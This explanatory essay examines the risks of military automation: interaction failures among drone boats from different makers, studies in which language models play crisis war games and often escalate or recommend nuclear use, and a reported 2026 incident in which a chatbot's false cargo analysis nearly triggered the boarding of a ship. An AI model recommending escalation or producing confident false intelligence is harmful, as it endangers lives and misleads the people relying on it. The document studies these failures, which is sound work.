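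Normal accident theory is also a weak basis for forecasts, because complexity and coupling have no agreed units and almost any system looks complex after it has failed. It gives us reason to think that fast boats from several makers are more accident-prone than slow ones from a single maker, but we can't use it to estimate whether there will be one collision a year or fifty.

### Counting the combinations

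Testing every combination in advance quickly becomes impossible. Suppose a fleet has ten types of vehicle, each with five operating modes, such as remote control, autonomous travel, following a target, idling and being under tow. There are 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs of different types, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of modes, for a total of 1,125. If one vehicle of every type is present, the group has 5^10 = 9,765,625 possible combinations of modes.

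In general, *n* types with *m* modes each make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, *m*² times as many pairings of modes, and *m*^*n* joint states, which grow fastest in number.

| | Pairs of types | Pairings of modes | Joint states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 types, 5 modes | 45 | 1,125 | 9,765,625 |
| 10 types, 6 modes | 45 | 1,620 | 60,466,176 |
| 20 types, 5 modes | 190 | 4,750 | about 95 trillion |

Growth in both the number of types and the number of modes is realistic. If each of the ten hulls can run either of two companies' software, testers effectively have 20 types. New jobs add modes. Sarah Weinstein, who commands the GARC's unit, said the boat began with "a limited skill set" (Military Times, *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*, 2026). Her sailors have since also used it for escort and surveillance.

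At ten minutes per test, day and night, the 1,125 pairings would take about eight days. The 9,765,625 joint states would take 186 years.

The larger number makes testing look harder than it is. Most joint states are probably harmless, since many of the vehicles will be too far apart to affect each other. A sensible tester would start with the pairings. Each trial with all ten vehicles covers 45 of them, so covering all 1,125 would take at least 25 trials, and in practice a few dozen well-chosen ones would be enough.

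Public information about the two accidents suggests that each required only a particular combination of two boats' states. In June, a boat was in autonomy mode while another boat was towing it. In July, a moving boat hit a stalled one. A tester could have found either combination without checking anywhere near 9.8 million states, provided that it was on the list of combinations to test. But the procedure in June forbade autonomy mode under tow, so there was little reason to test it, and nobody designs a "stalled" mode. Omissions from the list may therefore matter more than its length.

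Someone also has to be responsible for how separately built boats behave together. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) that the Navy generally organised its work on autonomous systems by individual platform and by domain (air, surface or undersea). Officials said that unclear responsibilities caused inefficiency and confusion. The findings date from a classified report of March 2025, before the accidents, so they don't explain what went wrong. But an office responsible for one boat has little reason to test how that boat behaves near another office's boat.

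The Navy has since put one executive in charge of buying autonomous systems. For medium-sized drone vessels, according to The Maritime Executive's *GAO*, it now expects developers to deliver a working product without upfront development money from the Navy. This should eliminate some bad boats. It could also reward companies for building a boat that works well alone, unless the Navy's acceptance tests include other companies' boats.

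### Simulation and common standards

Simulation makes it much faster to test this many joint states. If a simulated encounter takes one second, a thousand computers can run all 9,765,625 in less than three hours. If the details of an encounter matter, there are more cases to run. Ten distances, ten relative speeds and ten sea states multiply the number by a thousand, and the same computers would need 113 days. Testers can run a sample of these cases instead, and spend more time on those that come close to a collision.

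However, a simulator has to run each company's real software to find mismatches between companies. A simplified model of a competitor's boat would follow the manual, and where there is a mismatch, the boat may well not behave as the manual describes. Rivals may be reluctant to share their programs, and every update makes earlier results less reliable. The simulator also has to model the right physical details. It could not have reproduced the June accident without a towline, and it might have missed how the GARC rode up over the other boat if it left out waves.

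Common interface standards are another way to address the problem. If ten companies' systems all communicate directly, they need up to 45 translations between their formats, but with one shared format they need only ten, one per company. A standard can also define what "neutral" or "stop" means and require a boat to signal when it has stalled.

The Navy already has a shared control system for uncrewed vessels, cUxV. In a 2026 exercise with Australia and Britain, an Anduril seabed device and another company's sonar detected underwater drones and sent the drones' positions to Navy operators through Lattice, according to *Anduril Tracks Underwater Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise* (2026), an Anduril press release in Seapower Magazine. Getting several moving boats to avoid each other is harder than detecting drones and relaying their positions, because each boat must also respond correctly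 to what the others do.

A standard alone would not have prevented the June accident. The drone apparently received the dock operator's message and processed it correctly, but it was the wrong message to send to a boat under tow. Software can also exchange messages correctly and still follow conflicting rules. For example, two boats might both turn towards the same gap to avoid each other.

The May trial illustrates another disadvantage of shared software. A fleet that runs on one program has fewer mismatches, but a fault in that program can stop many boats at once, which is another example of common-cause failure. With several programs, fewer boats would have idled together, but there would have been more boundaries between companies where something else could go wrong. The Navy probably can't avoid both problems entirely, so it has to decide which it would rather accept.

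### "We do fail … a lot"

Anduril answered the reports about its tests with a blog post. According to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company argued that large integration events are the right place for faults to appear because they bring together systems built on different assumptions. The company said that several boats had to be towed ashore because of a software fault, which it fixed before testing resumed. It runs thousands of tests a year and regards failure as a necessary part of progress.

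Much of this is right. Any hidden conflicts between separately built products have to be found by testing them together in the water, and the Navy would learn very little if no trial ever failed. GAO likewise recommends developing such systems through repeated rounds of building and testing, as leading companies do. As far as is known, nobody was hurt in May.

The figures in Anduril's defence are less convincing. According to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, the company called the reported failures a "tiny fraction" of thousands of tests. That fraction leaves out any failures that journalists did not hear about. If a company ran 5,000 tests, 500 of them failed and newspapers reported five, the reported failures would be 0.1 per cent of the tests, but the real failure rate would be 10 per cent. Anduril also told Reuters that its Altius drone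 had flown more than 2,000 hours, but it did not give the results of those flights, and Reuters could not establish how many had failed.

The boat accidents should also be compared with the number of trials that combined several makers' boats, rather than with thousands of tests, most of which presumably involve one product and the company's own engineers. There were probably far fewer combined trials, and nobody has published how many there were or how many went wrong.

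The reply also leaves out the most serious complaint. In a routine follow-up report, four sailors wrote of continuous safety violations and said Anduril's representatives had misguided the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was corrected and checked immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Semafor that bad publicity is what happens "when you disrupt an industry", and the company blamed competitors for the stories. Competitors may well have encouraged reporters, but the safety complaint came from sailors in the Navy, Anduril's customer.

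A trial is a good place to discover a fault if the people nearby are protected from it and the next team hears about it. In June, the captain had no way to stop the drone and no display showing its mode. The May trial had shown that idle boats endanger other vessels, two months before a drone ran into a stalled boat in July. The software and the faults may have been quite different, and it is not public whether the July organisers knew about the May trial. But the companies began to share safety lessons only after the June accident.

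### From trials to war

These incidents are good evidence of how drone boats can fail, but they give almost no basis for estimating a failure rate in war. The number of trials is unknown, and the three incidents became public partly because someone talked to reporters. Engineers have changed the boats since. The danger in war could be lower than in these early trials, because the software was immature and testers were deliberately testing its limits. It could also be higher, because the trials had support vessels close by and no opponent jamming signals or trying to deceive the boats.

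The risk of a collision can also grow faster than the number of boats, because each added boat could collide with any of the others. Six boats make 15 pairs, and 30 boats make 435. If each pair had a 1 in 10,000 chance of colliding on a given day, the chance of at least one collision would be 0.15 per cent for six boats and 4.3 per cent for 30. Five times as many boats would make a collision more than 28 times as likely. Boats mostly affect those nearby, so the real increase would probably be smaller, but a forecast for a swarm based on past accidents per boat would still be misleading.

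Later trials have tested interaction more directly. In 2026 the South Korean shipbuilder HD Hyundai and Anduril ran their combined software on a 368-ton vessel near Long Beach. The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy* reports that the demonstration included coordination between several vessels and responses to system failures, the kind of testing needed after the 2025 accidents. The demonstration lasted about three and a half hours. Even if there were no failures in that time, the upper bound on the failure rate under the rule of three would be 0.86 an hour.

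In July 2026, according to Military Times, US Central Command sent three Corsairs against a repair site for ships and submarines at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base. American forces had never used sea drones in combat before. Days later, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026), a GARC with an explosive warhead blew a hole in a decommissioned warship off Hawaii while a second GARC filmed it. Both operations seem to have worked, but each used only a few boats of a single type, so neither tested what happens when large numbers of boats from different makers operate in the same water.

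## Interaction between opponents: language models in simulated crises

The US Navy can test how boats running L3Harris and Anduril software behave together, but it can't run the same test with a Chinese boat. Opponents hide how their systems work, and each side changes its own when it learns something about the other's. A test against a guess at the enemy's software may therefore be out of date before any fighting starts.

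Inspections would not help much either. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) recall in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that arms inspectors could measure a Russian missile's neutrons to tell whether it was a banned type or a permitted one that looked the same. Nobody has a comparable test for how another country's neural network will behave in a crisis.

An invented example shows why testing one side's software is not enough. Country A's software responds to foreign patrols by sending *a* times as many drones as it detects, and country B's software does the same with a factor of *b*. Each full exchange multiplies the number of drones by *a* × *b*. If both factors are 1.1, ten drones become almost a hundred after 12 exchanges. If A's factor is 1.1 but B's is 0.9, the number slowly shrinks. A's engineers can test their own factor perfectly and still not know whether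 the number of drones will grow or shrink. If it grows, leaders have 12 days to notice the build-up at one exchange a day, but only 12 minutes at one exchange a minute.

### The flash crash of 2010

The usual real-world comparison is with trading software. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the events in a joint report that September.

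At 2.32 p.m., a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on a leading share index. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast-trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. Between 2.41 and 27 seconds past 2.45, the price fell by more than 5 per cent. In the last 14 seconds of that fall, the fast-trading programs exchanged over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

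One second later, the exchange's software halted trading in the contracts for five seconds. The price then steadied and began to rise. Many individual shares kept falling for a few minutes because the halt did not cover them, and some sold for a penny. Most had recovered by 3 p.m., and the exchanges later cancelled the trades with the most absurd prices.

The crash shows how programs that follow their instructions can cause harm together. But war has no exchange that can pause both sides for five seconds, no common regulator that can collect everyone's records afterwards, and no way to undo the sinking of a ship.

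In other respects, the comparison with the flash crash overstates the danger of war. Trading orders arrive in a fraction of a second, while ships and most missiles need minutes or hours, and governments can leave the decision to attack to people. The flash crash is probably a better model for cyber operations or drone swarms at close range than for a confrontation between governments. However, this difference in speed could shrink. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue that the superpowers survived Cold War crises partly because they had hours to make decisions, and they expect AI to shorten that time.

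### Eight countries run by one model

Automated forces have rarely confronted each other openly, so researchers study simulated crises in which a large language model plays or advises a government. Armed forces have a practical interest in the results. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project that aims to use language models to draft operations plans and test those plans in automated war games.

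*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment with five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base. GPT-4-Base had not had the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. In each simulation, a single model played all eight invented countries, which chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack, over 14 simulated days. The simulations started with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident. Each model ran ten times from each starting point, making 150 simulations in total.

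Rivera and colleagues sorted the actions into six levels and gave level *x* a score of 2^*x* − 4. De-escalation scored −2, ordinary diplomacy 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and nuclear escalation 60. For each day, they added up each country's scores and averaged the totals over the eight countries.

In the neutral scenario, which had no initial incident, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. No model's score fell significantly over the two weeks in any scenario, and some scores jumped by more than half in a single turn with no obvious pattern. The evidence for these sudden jumps is stronger than the evidence for steady escalation, because most of the increases between the first and last day were too small to rule out chance. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. In the neutral scenario, nuclear attacks made up 0.2 per cent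 of GPT-3.5's actions and 7 per cent of GPT-4-Base's.

The score can mislead because it adds up all of a model's actions, so a lot of posturing can outweigh a nuclear war. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5 averaged 20.9 and GPT-4-Base 19.1, although GPT-4-Base made about 20 nuclear attacks per simulation and GPT-3.5 about one. GPT-3.5 scored higher because it took roughly twice as many actions in total.

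Copies of the same model, each with different instructions, also played all eight countries. Real opponents would probably use different models, and Rivera and colleagues did not test how different models would react to each other.

### A comparison with human experts

Without human players, it is hard to tell whether a model is unusually aggressive or the scenario would make anyone aggressive. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares people and models playing the same war game. The 214 human players came from the armed forces, intelligence, government and universities, and formed 48 teams. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated 80 games per set-up. In each game, the model wrote a discussion among six team members before choosing what to do.

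The game was set near Taiwan, where many small Chinese militia vessels faced an American carrier group. In the first round, teams set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second round, they had to respond after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. They could choose from 21 actions over the two rounds.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the human teams did, while GPT-4 matched the teams on ten actions and GPT-4o on nine. Where the models differed from the teams, they were not consistently more forceful. All three were more likely than people to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the new weapon select targets automatically.

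GPT-3.5 resembled people on most actions, but this did not make it safe. Some versions of its briefing listed the president's priorities, of which the first was to protect American lives and the third was to avoid escalating the crisis. GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included these priorities, possibly because it gave more weight to the first.

The models also failed to imitate different kinds of people. Lamparth and colleagues told the models that every team member was a strict pacifist in some games and an aggressive sociopath in others, and found no significant difference in the models' choices. The simulated players rarely disagreed with each other, even when the instructions called for argument. A planner who used these models to simulate a cautious or a reckless foreign leader would have seen much the same behavior from both. Newer models may do better,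 but planners would have to test this before relying on them.

### Turning escalation down

If a simple change of settings can make a model escalate less in a simulation, its escalation there may not be a reason to keep it out of government. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the neutral version of the eight-country game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They ran each variation ten times and used the same scoring system.

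One change was to the model's "temperature", which controls how randomly it chooses each word. Others added fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800 words.

| Variation | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0, no added text | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Instruction to balance objectives and risk | 4.61 | −28% |
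| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

A short summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8 per cent. With the instruction about de-escalation, nuclear attacks fell from an average of 0.08 per country per simulation to none. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

The experiment is good evidence that users can influence escalation, but weaker evidence that they can prevent it. Ten runs without a nuclear attack are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with an attack in about one run in four. Escalation scores also rose over the two weeks under every variation, though more slowly. The small model was also a somewhat easier test than Elbaum and Panter intended. They expected it to escalate faster than the earlier models, but its starting average of 6.37 was below the 9.8 and 20.9 that Rivera and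 colleagues reported for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

Even at a low temperature, a model's advice can vary with the wording of the question. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, asked five models to give advice in their own words. For most of them, rewording the question without changing its meaning could alter the advice more at a temperature of zero than randomness did at a normal temperature. Two officers who phrase the same question differently could therefore get different plans, even if each gets the same plan every time they ask.

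The more basic difficulty is that all eight countries received the calming instruction. In a real crisis, one government might tell its model to de-escalate while its opponent tells its model to win. Elbaum and Panter did not test that combination, which could end in peace or in the de-escalating side losing what it was trying to protect.

Escalation scores also don't measure how a war is fought. A conventional attack on a barracks and one on a hospital can fall into the same category, and a model that never uses nuclear weapons could still break the laws of war. Drinkall addressed this gap by measuring civilian harm in 90 simulated conflicts in three regions, using GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three models attacked civilian targets, with Llama choosing an average of 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. On Drinkall's scale, the average civilian harm of the models' actions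 rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones, an increase that a short test could miss.

### Nuclear crises between rival models

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the early Cold War. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

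On every turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. They chose from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne placed the options on a numerical scale but showed the models only descriptions of them. On this scale, 125 is nuclear signalling (which stops short of using any weapon), 450 is the use of tactical nuclear weapons, 850 is a threat of strategic nuclear attack and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war.

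At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once.

The rules behind these figures encouraged escalation. Each turn, the side that had chosen the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a big enough lead won the game, so conceding was usually a bad move. Nuclear combat destroyed forces on both sides, but ruined cities, grieving families and voters had no effect on the result. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained leaders during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. That is possible, but a person playing to win under the same rules might also have escalated, and Payne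 had no human players for comparison.

The differences between pairs of models are more useful here. One scenario tested whether a country would stand by its allies. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. Against Claude, escalation peaked at 575, past the threshold for tactical nuclear weapons, and the game ended after 19 turns. When Claude played Gemini, escalation peaked at 850. Each pair played this scenario only once, so chance may explain part of the difference. Still, a government that tested GPT-5.2 only against itself would have learned little about how it behaves against a rival's model.

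An opponent's past behaviour was also a poor guide to what it would do next. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of them and lost every one it played against another model. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 per cent. In one of these, on what proved to be the last turn, Gemini predicted a conventional mobilisation, citing GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it announced. GPT-5.2 launched a broad nuclear campaign instead. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not be the only cause of the change. But an intelligence service that had watched GPT-5.2 only in slow crises would have underestimated it, as Gemini did.

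Payne also built accidents into the games. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of being raised one to three steps above the player's choice, and only that player knew the increase was unintended. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of games. This is unsurprising, since 20 such actions with a 10 per cent chance each give an 88 per cent probability of at least one accident. Both times that GPT-5.2 started an all-out nuclear war, it had chosen a lower action (725 in one game and 950 in the other), and an accident raised it to 1,000.

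Payne set the accident rate, so it can't be used to estimate how often real accidents happen. The games do show how a small failure becomes more dangerous when both sides are already near the top of the escalation scale. An accident that adds two steps to a border patrol leaves time for an apology, but the same accident during a limited nuclear strike may not. Some models also tried to benefit from their own accidents, reasoning that the opponent might now think them reckless.

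### Single decisions by newer models

Long games resemble real crises more closely than single decisions do, but after 40 turns of each side reacting to the other, it is difficult to tell which detail caused an escalation. *The Prompt War* (2025) gives this as a reason for asking models about one decision at a time, and repeats each scenario 100 times.

The largest test of this type is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, which Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues published in August 2026. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and turned these into 9,514 questions by changing the country that asks for advice and adding sentences about the danger. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each question five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional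 force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of these answers, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. The combined share of nuclear threats and nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Averaged over all the models, it was 31 per cent when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this difference isn't necessarily bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

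The same model often answered the same question differently. A model's five answers all agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent they included both nuclear and non-nuclear choices. A staff officer who asked once could not tell whether the answer was typical. Consistency did not guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions but also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers.

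Also in August, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reported far higher rates. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a board game against an opponent that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. Launching always won the game. Touchent varied how badly the country needed to launch and asked in four languages, with 30 runs of each combination. In English, GPT-5.2 recommended launching every time, even when the country was certain to win without launching.

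Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more sensitive to language. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93 per cent of English runs and 17 per cent of Japanese ones. When its country was far ahead, the rates were 40 per cent and zero. Touchent also kept the question in English but told the model which language to reason in. It launched in 93 per cent of runs when reasoning in English and 37 per cent when reasoning in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about Hiroshima and its survivors may have influenced what the model learned, although none of the models' reasoning mentioned Hiroshima. Five of the other models launched in most runs whatever the language, so translating the question is not a general safety measure.

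### One model, three launch rates

GPT-5.2 took part in the last three experiments, so they offer an unusually direct look at why results disagree.

| Experiment | Task | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent, in English | One move in a game that a launch always wins | 100% of runs |
| Payne | Up to 40 turns against another model | 64% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | One choice from five options | Under 2% of answers |

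Part of the gap arises because one experiment counts whole games and the other counts single decisions. If GPT-5.2 had a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, and the turns were independent, it would use them at least once in 28 per cent of games lasting 16 turns, about the average for Payne's games. This difference in counting does not explain the remaining 36 percentage points.

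The wording of the task probably accounts for much of it. Touchent's instructions said that the country's leaders expected to win, and contained nothing about civilians. Even wording that seems neutral can matter. Adding an instruction to reason in English to a question already in English raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent. An army's standing instructions to a model could easily have effects of that size, and nobody would notice without testing them.

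The list of permitted actions also affects the results. Jensen and colleagues repeated some questions with "none of the above" added, and the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Most of the alternatives they proposed were close to an option already on the list, often with conditions attached, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. A list without such compromises can make a model look more extreme, or more peaceful, than it would if it answered in its own words.

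Differences between models are just as large. In the English version of Touchent's level scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched and Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs, although the same company makes both. An old result for "Claude" or "GPT" is therefore poor evidence about the version an army buys next. The companies have already released successors to the GPT, Claude and Gemini models in these experiments.

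Finally, nothing real was at stake. Touchent used a board game partly because some models refused to answer a direct question about launching nuclear weapons. People in war games also know that nobody will die, and fear may make them more careful in a real crisis. A language model receives text in both a game and a crisis, so real danger would affect its answer only through what its operators type and what it has learned about such text in training. More realistic wording can reduce this problem but can't reproduce the fear of the people who would have to act on the model's advice.

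### People in command of automated forces

A government that uses a language model in a crisis would almost certainly have people decide what to do with the model's advice. War games with human players are therefore needed alongside the simulations. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a war-gaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, helped to design both the eight-country simulation and the Taiwan game. Rivera and colleagues cite her earlier games as evidence that people usually take more cautious or calming steps than the models in the eight-country simulation did.

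In the human half of the Taiwan game, some teams learned that the new AI-enabled weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not. The description of the crew's training also varied. Neither difference had a statistically significant effect on the teams' choices, but China's attitude after the misfire did. The experts may have thought that any new weapon was risky in such a tense place. A moderate effect could also have gone undetected, since each group had only about 24 teams. But if the result is right, better information about a weapon's reliability may not make leaders more careful with it.

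For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND ran a war game set in a future Asian crisis in which AI and autonomous weapons were widespread on both sides. Players signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their weapons had, and the weapons' speed led to unintended escalation. The researchers also thought that machines would be worse than people at understanding an opponent's signals, especially signals meant to calm a crisis.

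Switching weapons to automatic can deter an attack because the opponent knows that nobody will have time to hesitate, but it may also leave nobody time to correct a mistake. A drone that crosses a boundary because of a navigation fault might start an exchange of fire before either commander knows about the fault. The RAND game makes this sequence believable, but people invented both the crisis and the weapons' behaviour, so the game is not evidence of how often real weapons would react this way.

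Human players do not always limit escalation. In the Taiwan game, 65 per cent of the human teams that took calming steps in the first round took aggressive ones in the second. The figure was 73 per cent for GPT-4, a difference within the margin of error, and about 85 per cent for the other two models. The scenario itself seems to have pushed both people and models towards force.

### From a tendency to a rate

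The strongest findings come from experiments that changed one factor, such as the model's temperature setting, the language it reasons in or the country asking for advice, and kept everything else the same. They show that a model can escalate under stated conditions and that users can make escalation more or less likely. An army can use such tests to reject a model or improve the model's instructions, even without knowing how often real crises occur.

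The share of simulated crises that end in nuclear war doesn't tell us what share of real crises would. For a model's advice to cause escalation, the model has to recommend it, leaders have to follow the recommendation, and the opponent has to respond in kind. As an invented example, leaders might follow such advice 20 per cent of the time, and the opponent might then respond in kind 10 per cent of the time. If the model recommended escalation at GPT-5.2's rate of 2 per cent from the multiple-choice test, its advice would lead to escalation in 1 crisis in 2,500. At the 100 per cent rate from the board game, it would do so in 1 in 50. Simulations between models alone can't measure how often leaders would follow the advice or how often opponents would respond in kind. Kempkey and colleagues break the path from a small war to a great-power war into similar steps, but judge each step in words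 because they don't think the evidence supports precise numbers.

Jensen and colleagues recommend studying whether models change the decisions of the people they advise. A suitable experiment would give some human teams a model's advice and others none, use different models on the two sides, and let each side revise its instructions between rounds without telling the other. If advice raised the share of games that escalate from 10 to 20 per cent, researchers would need about 200 games with advice and 200 without to have a good chance of detecting the increase. With two teams per game, each the size of those in the Taiwan game, they would need roughly 3,600 experts, 17 times as many as Lamparth and colleagues recruited.

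## New systems: chatbots in military intelligence and the Chinese cargo ship, 2026

In the simulated crises, researchers asked language models what a government should do. In the spring of 2026, a chatbot contributed to a real near miss by answering a simpler question about a ship's cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that an American intelligence report had wrongly claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The United States was at war with Iran at the time, partly over Iran's nuclear ambitions, and its forces prepared to board the ship.

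### From the manifest to the boarding party

An analyst in US special operations asked a chatbot about intelligence from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii on the ship's manifest (its cargo list). According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, which retells CNN's account in detail, the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

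Commanders treated the report as accurate. Armed personnel got ready to board, and military aircraft took off. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the intelligence more closely, found the chatbot's mistake and cancelled the operation. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

All of this comes from unnamed sources. Four people told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship, and two of them described the boarding party. Neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii responded to CNN's questions. Many other outlets carried the story, but they mostly repeated CNN's report, so they don't independently confirm it.

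CNN could not find out what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. A former senior official told CNN that the government's tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", so the difference may matter more for secrecy than for accuracy. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* notes that the ship's name and the exact date are not public either.

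It is also unclear how the secret material reached the chatbot. In most accounts, the chatbot combined the sources, but The Indian Express's *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst gave it the mixture. If the chatbot searched the databases itself, it may have picked documents about a different ship or shipment. If the analyst chose the documents, the chatbot probably misinterpreted them.

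One source said that the report "almost started a war". That is one person's guess about what China would have done, and Perfil rightly notes that the public evidence can't confirm or refute it. A similar mistake in 1993 did not lead to fighting. The United States accused the Chinese container ship Yinhe of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. But China had agreed to that inspection, and an armed boarding during a war would have been much more dangerous.

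### How a fluent answer can be false

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Engineers train the model by adjusting its internal numbers, first so that it predicts real text well and later so that it gives answers people rate highly. This training generally makes true statements more likely, but no step in the calculation checks whether the finished sentence is true.

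People call false output of this kind "hallucination". NDTV's *How An AI-Generated Intelligence Report Almost Triggered US-China War* (2026) says it can take several forms, including an invented detail, a misread document or a conclusion the evidence doesn't support.

Suppose a manifest lists 40 vacuum pumps, and an analyst asks a chatbot whether any of the cargo could be for a nuclear programme. Such pumps are used in food packaging, but some types can also be used to enrich uranium. Much of what people have written about Iran, ships and vacuum pumps concerns smuggling, so the model is likely to mention enrichment. Once it has written "these pumps are components of", it has to continue with words that fit, and any reasons it adds will fit too. A good model may well reply that the manifest doesn't show what the pumps are for. But the analyst's question makes an alarming answer more likely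 than a neutral request to describe the cargo would.

Combining sources creates more chances for error. Suppose the conclusion depends on five inferences, such as what the item is, who is buying it and whether an intercepted conversation refers to this ship. If each is right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five are right only 77 per cent of the time (0.95^5). The conclusion can still sound as certain as one that depends on a single, well-documented fact.

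The type of error also determines who can catch it. Anyone who compared the chatbot's answer with the manifest would notice an invented item, but a reviewer would have to know something about industrial pumps to notice that the chatbot had misjudged a real one. According to Perfil, the officials who stopped the operation found inconsistencies when they went back to the original data, so the mistake was apparently visible to someone who read the documents. The analyst presumably had access to at least some of them.

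### What the standard format hid

Most people know that an answer in a chatbot's window could be nonsense, but the officers read the text in an analyst's report. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* says that military decision-makers are used to treating documents in that format as reliable. Chip.pl's Polish commentary *Fałszywy raport AI poruszył wojsko. To już nie jest zabawna halucynacja chatbota* (2026) calls this a kind of laundering of authority. The text gained credibility by passing through an analyst, even though the analyst had not found the error.

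The second use of AI may have made this worse in two ways. First, rewriting can remove doubt, as "could be consistent with nuclear components" easily becomes "nuclear components" when someone asks for a concise report. Nobody has published the chatbot's original answer, so it is impossible to tell whether this happened. Second, writing the report by hand would have given the analyst a reason to go back to the manifest and check each claim.

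Under American standards for intelligence analysis, analysts are supposed to describe their sources and explain how uncertain their judgements are, which should protect readers against false confidence. But a language model can write plausible statements about sources and confidence, because intelligence reports contain many of them. A reader would then see a statement of confidence that no person had worked out.

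A warning that AI helped to write a report would be easy to add, and the commanders would have learned something important from it. Such warnings would lose their value if nearly every report carried one, as may have happened with the alerts about old records before the Minab strike. Linking each important claim to the line in the manifest or intercept that supports it would be more useful, because a reader could check the one claim on which a boarding depends without rereading everything.

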